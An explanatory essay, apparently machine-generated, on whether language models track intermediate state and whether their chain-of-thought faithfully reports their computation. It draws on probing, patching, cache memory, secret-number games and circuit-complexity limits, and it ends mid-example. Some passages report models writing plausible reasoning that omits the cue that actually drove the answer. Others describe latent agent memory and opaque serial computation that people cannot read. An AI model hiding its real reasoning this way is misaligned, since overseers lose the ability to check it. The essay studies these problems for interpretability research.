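# Do language models keep an internal record of their reasoning, and does chain-of-thought report it?

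## What it means for a model to have a state and for its text to report it

A large language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece at a time. Given a problem that takes several steps, a current model usually writes out some working before it answers, and the working reads much like a person's. Researchers disagree about how to interpret it. The results of the earlier steps must be stored either in the numbers inside the network or in the words already written, and those words don't necessarily describe what the network computed.

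### How a transformer produces text

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides text generation into five operations: tokenise, run the network, select, append and render. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the network runs once over the whole sequence and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule converts the scores to probabilities and picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability (sampling). The program appends that token to the sequence and starts another forward pass on the longer sequence. Rendering turns the tokens into readable characters only for the user, and later forward passes take the tokens as input, not the characters.

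Inside a forward pass, each token position has its own vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer performs two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

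$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn stands for attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Every position produces a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of that position's value it takes in. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so what layer 5 writes is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. The vectors and the temporary values inside each layer are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the parameters, which were set during training.

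Chain-of-thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and then reads as input. Telling a model to think step by step is often enough to produce it. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain-of-thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. In May 2026, one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes this result and how unsettled the science of chain-of-thought remains.

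Mechanically, chain-of-thought is nothing more than the append step repeated. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write it as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$: the model $\mathcal{M}$ reads the sequence so far, $S_k$, and its output token goes on the end. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. Such a person would do some sums mentally and write down only the results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and a visitor could easily misread the board. (Real systems keep some earlier work in a key-value cache, but only to save recomputing it from the tokens.)

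### Three cups

A small puzzle makes the distinctions easier to remember. Three cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, then those in positions 1 and 3.

| Swap | Position of the ball afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | 2 |
| (1,2) | 1 |
| (2,3) | 1 |
| (1,3) | 3 |

The ball's position after each swap is the state, meaning the facts that hold at that point and that the next step needs. Someone who starts after the second swap, knowing only that the ball is at position 1, can finish the puzzle. State tracking means working out the current state after a series of changes. In this puzzle, the two 1s are intermediate results and 3 is the answer.

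A model can answer 3 without computing the ball's intermediate positions. Together, the three swaps have the same effect as a single swap of positions 2 and 3. (A ball that starts at 1 goes to 2, then to 3, then back to 1.) A model could therefore combine the swaps first and apply the result to the starting position, without computing that the ball was ever at position 1. It could also have seen this puzzle in training, or guess, which works one time in three. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model tracked anything.

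### Four questions that often run together

When people ask whether a model "really" reasons in its chain-of-thought, they may mean any of these:

1. Is the state encoded in the activations?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Does the written text state it?
4. Does the answer depend on that text?

A yes to one does not bring a yes to the others, and the cups show why.

Suppose an outside program can read the ball's position after the second swap, 1, from the model's activations, but the model gets its answer by combining the swaps instead. The state is then encoded but unused, so overwriting the 1 with a 2 doesn't change the model's answer of 3. In their survey, Barez and colleagues mention this kind of information, which remains from earlier processing but isn't used in any later computation.

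Now suppose the model answers immediately, without writing out any steps. If overwriting the 1 with a 2 changes the answer to 2 (the last swap does not touch position 2), the model was using the state. Without the overwrite, its text is only the token "3", which does not mention position 1.

The text can also state positions that don't affect the answer. For example, the model writes that the ball is at 1 after the first swap and at 1 after the second. An experimenter changes the second statement to "at 2" and lets the model continue, but it still answers 3. Attention can still reach the swaps in the prompt, so the model can work out the answer without using the positions it wrote.

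Conversely, a model could write each position with ten added, as 11, 11, 13, and subtract the ten whenever it reads a number back. Changing the second 11 to 12 would then change the answer, although no reader would recognise the numbers as positions. Levy and colleagues use such a shifted code to argue that tokens can work for the model in a way unrelated to their ordinary meaning. They argue only that this is possible, and how often real models do it is an empirical question.

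The text can even state the position when the activations did not encode it. If the network gives the tokens "1", "2" and "3" equal probability, the sampler may draw the correct one, "1", by chance. That token then becomes part of the input, and later forward passes can use it as if the model had worked it out.

An experimenter has to change the text to find out whether the answer depends on it. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with the answers that follow four kinds of working: the model's own, a correct one that the experimenter supplies, a copy with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for the extra forward passes that come with extra tokens, which might help regardless of the tokens' content. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate two properties, sufficiency and necessity. A chain-of-thought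 $C$ is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer $A$, that is, if the conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. This can be measured from transcripts. The working "1, 1, 3" is sufficient for anyone who reads it, whether or not the model used it. $C$ is necessary if changing it changes $A$, which can be tested only by intervening.

### Faithful, complete and plausible

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" recur in research on written reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation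 may be the worst outcome.

A chain of thought is faithful if its stated steps match the computation that produced the answer. "The ball goes to 1, stays at 1, goes to 3" is highly plausible working because it is short and correct. If the model instead combined the swaps, the working is unfaithful, and reading it carefully will not reveal that. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not have needed one. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlighting, even though it reveals nothing about how the system decides.

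A chain-of-thought can be faithful even when its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly writes that the last swap leaves the ball at position 1, and answers 1. If its computation contained the same mistake, the text reports it faithfully. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name four conditions for a faithful chain-of-thought: the steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, the text discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. They call the four jointly necessary, but they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. The second statement seems better.

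The third word, *complete*, describes a chain-of-thought that mentions every factor that influenced the answer. Suppose the cups prompt also contains the remark "my brother thinks it's under cup 3", and the remark raises the probability of the token "3". The working "1, 1, 3" may match the steps that the network carried out and still be incomplete, because it omits the remark. Researchers disagree about whether such an omission also makes the text unfaithful. Barez and colleagues count disclosure as part of faithfulness, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) treats the two as separate. The words can be kept separate, since a text can be faithful in what it states and still be incomplete. Jia and colleagues have a measurable counterpart of completeness, the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$. It is near zero when the prompt $P$ tells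 an observer who already has the chain-of-thought $C$ almost nothing more about the answer $A$.

We shouldn't expect a model's text to contain the whole computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, where each term is computed from all the earlier ones by $C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i C_{n-1-i}$. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs every number on the list, because 42 is 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. But the list doesn't explain how the program got 42, and a reader could not recover the formula from it with certainty. Likewise, "1, 1, 3" gives the result of each step but not how the network obtained it. Barez and colleagues accept this limit in their position paper. They require that the text identify the factors that mattered and relate them correctly, which a short text can do.

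Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring it that way, by model, by task and even by individual input. This is hard because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so every test is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these proxies can vary across tasks and models. Jia and colleagues found that their own measures ranked two open models differently. They gave the models test questions with a hint added and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Other language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Measures based on the uncertainty of the answer and on its sensitivity to individual tokens gave the same ranking, but a measure that blocks the answer's access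 to the chain-of-thought and records how much the prediction shifts reversed it.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For the cups, the experimenter would run the model on a few thousand puzzles, save the residual stream at the token that ends the second swap, label each saved vector with the true position of the ball, and fit a linear function from vectors to positions. If the probe then gets the position right on new puzzles, the vectors contain it in a form that a linear function can extract. Belinkov (2021) reviews what can go wrong in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe may memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang devised a control that replaces the true labels with random ones and trains the probe again. Only the gap between the two accuracies is evidence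 about the model, and flexible, nonlinear probes often show a small gap. A powerful enough probe could also track the ball itself, using a vector that held only copies of the starting position and the swaps.

Even a simple probe that passes the control shows only that the information is present. The experimenter trains the probe separately on saved activations, without involving the model's later layers, which may never use the direction the probe found. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the position might be there in a form that this probe cannot extract.

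Activation patching tests for use. The experimenter runs a second puzzle with the same swaps and the ball starting at position 3, which takes it through positions 3, 2 and 2, and saves the activations at the second swap, when the ball is at 2. Then the experimenter reruns the original puzzle, puts the saved values in at the same layer and the same token, and lets the rest of the forward pass proceed normally. If the answer moves from 3 towards 2, something in the patched values affects the answer. The effect of patching a part $S$ of the model on input $x$ is

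$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ stands for the saved values, and $M$ could be the score of "3" minus the score of "2". A whole vector carries much besides the ball's position, so a sharper version replaces only the component that lies along the probe's directions. A null result is hard to interpret. The network may hold the position in several places, or later tokens may go back to the prompt and work it out afresh, and then the answer survives even though the model normally uses the state that the experimenter overwrote.

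One successful patch on one kind of question is still a narrow finding. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, anyone who claims to have found a representation needs a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it across different contexts and operations. For example, if a set of activations means "the ball is at 1", altering it should change the replies to both "where is the ball?" and "which cups are empty?"

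### Transcript or story

One simple view of chain-of-thought is that the written steps are the steps that led to the answer, so reading them is a way to inspect the model's computation. Many researchers work as if this were true. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from spring 2024 to June 2025, and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

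On the other view, the network reaches its answer by a separate process, and the text is an after-the-fact justification that plays no part in producing it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, collects findings that support each view. In some experiments, models use their written steps as external memory. In others, a stray cue in the prompt changes the answer, and the model writes a plausible derivation that doesn't mention the cue.

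The two views make different predictions about the cups. If the text is a transcript, the activations should hold position 1 when the model writes it, and changing the 1 written after the second swap to a 2 should change the answer to 2. If the text is a story told afterwards, a probe should be able to find the 3 before the model writes any working, and the edit should not change the answer.

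## Where a transformer can keep an intermediate result

Whether or not the written steps report the model's actual reasoning, something has to hold the ball's position while the model works. Boman describes a language model as a multi-tape Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes. Seven tapes hold the raw prompt, the token history, the tokeniser's rules, the model's parameters, the work state (activations and any key-value cache), the scores for the next token, and the rendered text. Of these, only the token history and the work state can carry the ball's position from one step to the next. The prompt, the rules and the parameters stay fixed, the scores last only until the program picks a token, and the rendered text is only for the user. Boman uses the tapes as bookkeeping and grants that one could divide the same system differently. Many deployed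 systems also keep notes or files outside the model.

| Place | How long it lasts | What can read it | Can anything overwrite it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | One forward pass | Higher layers, and later positions through attention | Layers only add to it, though an addition can cancel an earlier one |
| Key-value cache | While the program continues the same sequence of tokens | Attention in the same layer at later positions | No |
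| Written tokens | While they stay in the context | Every layer, and people | No, though a program can delete them |
| Notes and files | Until someone or some program deletes them | The model, once a program copies them into the prompt, and people | Yes |

After a forward pass, the program stores every layer's keys and values in the key-value cache, because later positions will use them. It can discard the residual stream.

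### Which way information flows

A transformer's computation can be laid out as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers stacked from bottom to top. Information moves right and up through this grid, never down. Each layer computes its keys and values from what the layers below it have written, so a result that layer 20 writes at one position first appears in layer 21's keys and values. Later positions can read it in layer 21 or above, but not in layer 20 or below.

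Suppose a 24-layer model works through the cups one swap at a time, without writing anything. By layer 8, it has the ball's position after the first swap, stored at the token that ends that swap. From layer 9 on, the token that ends the second swap can read this position. If each further swap takes seven layers, the model finishes the second in layer 15 and the third in layer 22. A fourth swap would need layers 23 to 29, but the model has only 24.

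Writing the intermediate result down solves this problem. If the program samples the token "1" after the second swap, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so all 24 layers can use it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a standard transformer has no other way to pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

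A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$ bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. One token is enough for the ball's position, since distinguishing three positions needs only 1.6 bits. Larger states take more tokens than this arithmetic suggests. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that 110 to 281 bits would fit in 7 to 17 tokens, but the model reading the notes needed about 20 tokens of ordinary language for each component of the state. A compact code halved the number of tokens, but the model decoded it less reliably.

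### What the cache lacks

An ordinary program would store the ball's position in a variable called `ball`. It would set `ball` to 2, then 1, then 1, then 3. Each assignment would overwrite the previous value, so only the 3 would remain at the end.

If a transformer writes out the same positions, its cache ends up with vectors for all four. Nothing marks the 3 as current, and nothing is called `ball`. To answer "where is the ball?", attention has to favour the latest entry, and ordinary attention gives every entry some weight. It turns matching scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. If the latest entry scores 3 points more than each of the three older ones, its weight is

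$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+3} \approx 0.87,$$

and the old positions share the other 13%. With thirty older entries and the same margin, the latest one gets only 40%. A trained model can learn larger margins, but it has to learn them. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found that when Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning about a file lock that had since changed, its answers favoured the outdated value.

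Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, describes a cache that overwrites old entries. An ordinary cache appends each new key and value, and attention scores all the stored keys and mixes their values. Brösamle's version is a dictionary with binary keys. Writing to an existing key replaces its value, and a lookup returns the value stored under that exact key, or zero if there is none. Brösamle proves that a transformer with this attention and a chain-of-thought can simulate a word-RAM, the standard abstract model of a computer with numbered memory cells. Earlier work had proved much the same for attention that takes the best-matching key and, in a tie, the most recent one. That version doesn't need overwriting, since old entries can stay as long as attention always skips them, although overwriting saves space.

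The tokens and the parameters also fully determine the keys and values in the cache, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) note in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. Chance enters only when the program samples a token, so they conclude that a number which a model "decides" on without writing it leaves no trace in the hardware. This is right for a random choice but too strong for a result that the network computes from the prompt, such as the ball's position, because the cache can hold that result and running the same tokens again would reproduce it.

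### What disappears between turns

Suppose a reasoning model works out the ball's positions in its chain-of-thought and replies "3". If the user then asks where the ball was after the second swap, the model can look up the "1" it wrote only if that reasoning is still in its input. This depends on the chat template, the code that assembles a conversation into one sequence of tokens before each turn. The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 templates remove the reasoning from earlier turns by default. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, Anthropic's interface did the same for earlier Claude models but keeps the reasoning for newer ones, and OpenAI lets developers send it back.

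When the template cuts out the reasoning, the model can also lose information cached at later tokens. When the model processed the "3" in its reply, attention could reach the reasoning, so the cached vectors for that "3" may also have contained the earlier positions. But those vectors depend on every token before them, so the program has to recompute them from the shorter sequence. The model can still answer the user's question by working through the swaps again, because they are in the prompt. It could not recover something it had picked at random in its reasoning.

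### Silent numbers and words

Several studies in 2025 and 2026 told models to choose something, keep it to themselves and answer questions about it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10. In separate conversations they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. A model that has settled on some number $x$ and answers honestly should satisfy

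$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x=i) = 1.$$

Eleven of the models had sums below 0.05, which means they answered no to almost every question. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, mostly because it answered yes to 7. That was probably luck, since the same model's sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

In another of their games, GPT-4o silently chose an object and answered up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. In 86.5% of the runs, its answers eventually fitted no object on the list. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the missing internal state, but most of these failures must have some other cause, because 72.5% of the runs in their control experiment still ended in contradiction when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so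 on.

Huang and colleagues' number trick shows more clearly the difference between models with and without written working. The model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to copy, shuffle and discard them. Whatever the four numbers were, the last one left should equal one that the model set aside earlier. Without written working, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials and most succeeded in under 6%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its use of reasoning tokens as a scratchpad.

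Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, checked the model's choice after each question by copying the conversation into a side branch and asking there which item it had picked. GPT-4o's pick changed in 43% of turns in a number game, even though a judge model found no contradictions in its visible answers. They had turned off random sampling for GPT-4o, so it seems to have worked out a new pick from each longer conversation.

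In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) stopped games of hangman after four turns and split each game into branches. The first branch asked the model for its secret word, and each of the others asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes to the word it gave in the first branch and no to the rest. They also ran a game in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. The scores below are ranges over four open models.

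| What the model could keep | Hangman | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation plus a retrieval memory | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Retrieval memories hardly helped with hangman, because they store what appears in the conversation and the secret word never appeared there. The low scores with private notes in the diagnosis game come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which tended to reveal the illness.

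Newer products still fail. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice. The host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right and in place, and how many are right but misplaced. In every game, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the experimenters guessed 73685, it said two digits were right.

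### Could the cache have held the secret?

Baldelli and colleagues argue that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot do this task. If the board shows "_a_e", the secret could be "cake" or "lane", and when the player guesses K, the correct reply depends on which word it is. The model's reply probabilities depend only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so they can't be right for both words.

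The proof requires that the same conversation could go with either secret, which is true if the host picks at random. But a model that always picks "cake" after a given opening would answer correctly every time, and the player still couldn't tell "cake" from "lane" until the K. Such a model could keep "cake" in the cache or recompute it at every turn. The proof therefore rules out a free choice that the model never writes down, but not a fixed choice that it computes from the opening.

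*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the cache can also carry information that no token states. The researchers ran an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, over a fixed opening exchange. While the model filled the cache, they added a vector for a concept such as "death" to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question, and from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injection. Under the best prompt, the model's late layers could also identify "programming" from a list of nine concepts almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

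However, the researchers chose that concept and put it there themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing a model keeping an item internally without writing it. Models told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence represented aquariums in their activations on that sentence. But the prompt supplied the word, so the models did not have to choose one privately.

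Training can also make a pick more stable without adding a new kind of memory. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty for moving away from its first pick, and the share of turns in which the pick changed fell from 37% to 14%. So at least some of the instability comes from what models have learned rather than from their architecture.

A model could pass a silent-item test without having stored anything. A host with no secret number can work out which numbers are still possible at each turn, pick one at random and score the guess against it, so the answers never conflict. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, games against such a host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against an honest host. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves more generally that a program that sees only the visible text can imitate a generator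 with hidden state, using computation roughly proportional to the number of states the generator could be in. Imitating a host who has chosen a number from 1 to 10 therefore takes little computation.

All these games test memory for a free choice. The intermediate results of a reasoning problem, such as the ball's position after the second swap, follow from the prompt, so a model that cannot remember a secret number may still track the ball accurately.

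### Do models need symbolic memory?

Some researchers attribute such failures to the lack of persistent symbolic memory, a store of named, discrete values that a system can write, overwrite and read back exactly. Entries in the cache are not named or overwritten, and activations are continuous vectors in which several things overlap. The text is discrete, but nothing forces it to describe a consistent state. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), stresses that a chain-of-thought does not by itself tie its tokens to a well-defined state or check that each step follows from the one before, so an early mistake stays in the context and later steps build on it. The survey recommends storing the critical parts of the state where a program can inspect them.

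The opposing argument is that vectors and text together can already store intermediate results. Tokens are discrete and persistent, and the model can read them back. If a model writes "ball: 1" and later "ball: 3", it has a named variable, provided attention finds the latest line that begins with "ball". The word-RAM proofs show that this is enough for general computation. Boman adds that a trained network may have the equivalent of a loop or stack even if the description of its architecture includes neither.

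This argument seems right about what is possible. But the proofs construct the parameters by hand, and training may not find anything similar. Qwen3-8B's stale answers about file locks show a trained model failing at the step the argument relies on, finding the latest value. We don't yet know how reliably trained models manage that step, or on which tasks.

### Other kinds of memory

Before transformers existed, researchers were building networks that could overwrite their own memory. Brösamle lists several, including Neural Random-Access Machines (2016), which trained a network to operate a memory through read and write instructions, and Neural Episodic Control (2017), which kept a growing dictionary and updated existing entries in place. Brösamle's own dictionary attention is a recent attempt to bring such a memory into language models. So far, the larger models, of up to 834 million parameters,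 only match ordinary transformers about half their size at predicting text.

Recurrent layers keep a state of fixed size and revise it at every token. In one current design, gated DeltaNet, the state is a matrix $S$ that maps keys to values:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The term in brackets removes what the matrix held under the key $k_t$, the last term writes the new value $v_t$, and $\alpha_t$ makes everything older fade. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length 1, looking up $k_t$ afterwards gives exactly $v_t$, so this is real overwriting. The limit is space. Keys that are not at right angles to each other interfere, and a matrix has room for only so many that are. When Brösamle tested small models on recalling pairs of tokens, gated DeltaNet failed once there were too many pairs, while ordinary attention coped. Hybrid models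 combine the two. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has both full attention and linear attention, the family to which gated DeltaNet belongs. (Recurrence also lets a model take more steps in a row without writing.)

Agents mostly store intermediate results as plain text outside the model. The private notes that Baldelli and colleagues gave their models usually took under 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as keeping all the reasoning required. In the best method, which was also the crudest, the model rewrites the whole note every turn. For games, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program draw the number, store it and score the guesses instead of the model.

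An outside store can also hold vectors. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this latent memory, and *The Latent Space* (2026) describes a system in which several agents share a key-value cache as working memory and coordinate without exchanging text. This saves computation, but people can no longer read what the agents store. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that if a model can read such a store, process the contents and write them back, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits how much reasoning may have gone into an entry without appearing as text.

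## How much reasoning fits between written tokens

Without written steps or an outside store, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take. This is why the 24-layer model that handled the cups one swap at a time ran out of layers at the fourth swap. It could handle more swaps by combining them in pairs. Given eight swaps, it could work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, of 5 and 6, and of 7 and 8 simultaneously, at different token positions. A second round would merge those four results into two, and a third would merge the two into one. If each round takes as many layers as a single swap did, the three rounds end in layers 8, 15 and 22, so eight swaps fit. Sixteen swaps don't fit, because they need a fourth round, which would end in layer 29.

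In general, $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed regardless of prompt length. Unless a faster method exists, any such model fails once the list is long enough.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes something simple from its inputs. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps the circuit takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs arrive.

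TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input length $n$ grows, though the number of gates may grow polynomially. The circuits use NOT gates, plus AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1). NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains more, but nobody has proved it.

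Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the argument. Each part of each layer can be replaced with a small circuit of fixed depth, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total depth is fixed too. Attention needs majority gates because it averages over many positions. The result assumes that the network's numbers have about $\log n$ bits each.

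*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits and round after every operation, as real hardware does. These transformers stay within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, so on long enough inputs they can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

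### Why the standard hard case has five objects

Tracking three cups is too easy to test this limit. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, or a rotation combined with one particular swap. To find the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements, a circuit can count the swaps before each entry, reverse the entry's rotation if the count is odd, and add up the rotations modulo 3. Majority gates can do this counting and adding in fixed depth. A longer version of the same method works for four objects.

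Nobody knows such a shortcut for five objects. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as anything in NC¹. His proof represents logical operations as lists of rearrangements. Suppose a list has four steps, which are *a*, *b*, undo *a* and undo *b*. The steps involving *a* happen only if condition A holds, and those involving *b* only if B holds. If either condition fails, the remaining steps cancel and each object ends where it started. If both hold, the objects can end up elsewhere, so the list computes "A and B".

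With five objects, one can choose *a* and *b* so that each moves all five in a cycle and the result is another such cycle. That result can serve as the *a* of a larger list, so the trick nests to any depth. With three or four objects, enough nesting always leaves every object where it started. Each level of nesting makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of only polynomial length.

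If a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could compose these permutations, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The usual claim that transformers cannot compose them without writing therefore depends on the unproved assumption that the classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the constant-bit model, the claim needs no such assumption, because theorists have proved that the five-object problem lies outside AC⁰. Neither version of the claim gives the list length at which a particular model fails, and a deep model may handle quite long lists.

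Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object problem from scratch. Without chain-of-thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With chain-of-thought, the models learned the task well. The chain also supplies more training labels. To test whether these explained the gain, the researchers trained other models to predict the partial results without reading them back in, and those models did not solve the task. But with the extra labels, even shallow models could do addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰, on inputs of reasonable length.

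### What written steps add

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. At each step it looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate and writes the result. Later steps can then read that result as an input, at depth zero. For the five-object problem, the model could write the arrangement after each permutation, using one token each time because five objects have only 120 arrangements.

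The gain depends on how many tokens the model writes compared with the length of its input, $n$. Most of the cases below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including composing permutations of five objects |
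| About $n^2$ | Also whether a path of one-way links connects two points |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain the row for $\log n$, which is surprising at first, by noting that $\log_2 n$ tokens, each a 0 or a 1, have only $n$ possible combinations. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written, so a short chain adds width but no real depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit was slightly looser, but they too knew of no concrete problem that a logarithmic chain makes solvable.

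Merrill and Sabharwal prove what written steps make possible for idealised transformers, in which attention splits its weight evenly among the best matches and the normalisation step is slightly modified. Only their comparison with transformers that write nothing depends on the complexity classes being different. All of these results concern what some setting of the parameters could do, not what training finds.

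### Counting operations between readable tokens

These theorems describe how computational requirements grow with the input, but not how much a particular model can compute before it has to write something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure of this called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform without passing through readable text.

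Their gates either combine two numbers (by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, for example) or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. For a network $f_\theta$ with $S$ parameters, they define

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates polynomial in $S$, and $P$ over the paths through $C$. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any function look shallow. To get the opaque serial depth of a whole system, one marks the points that people can read, such as the tokens, and takes the deepest computation that leads to any marked point from the marked points before it.

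Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 operations.
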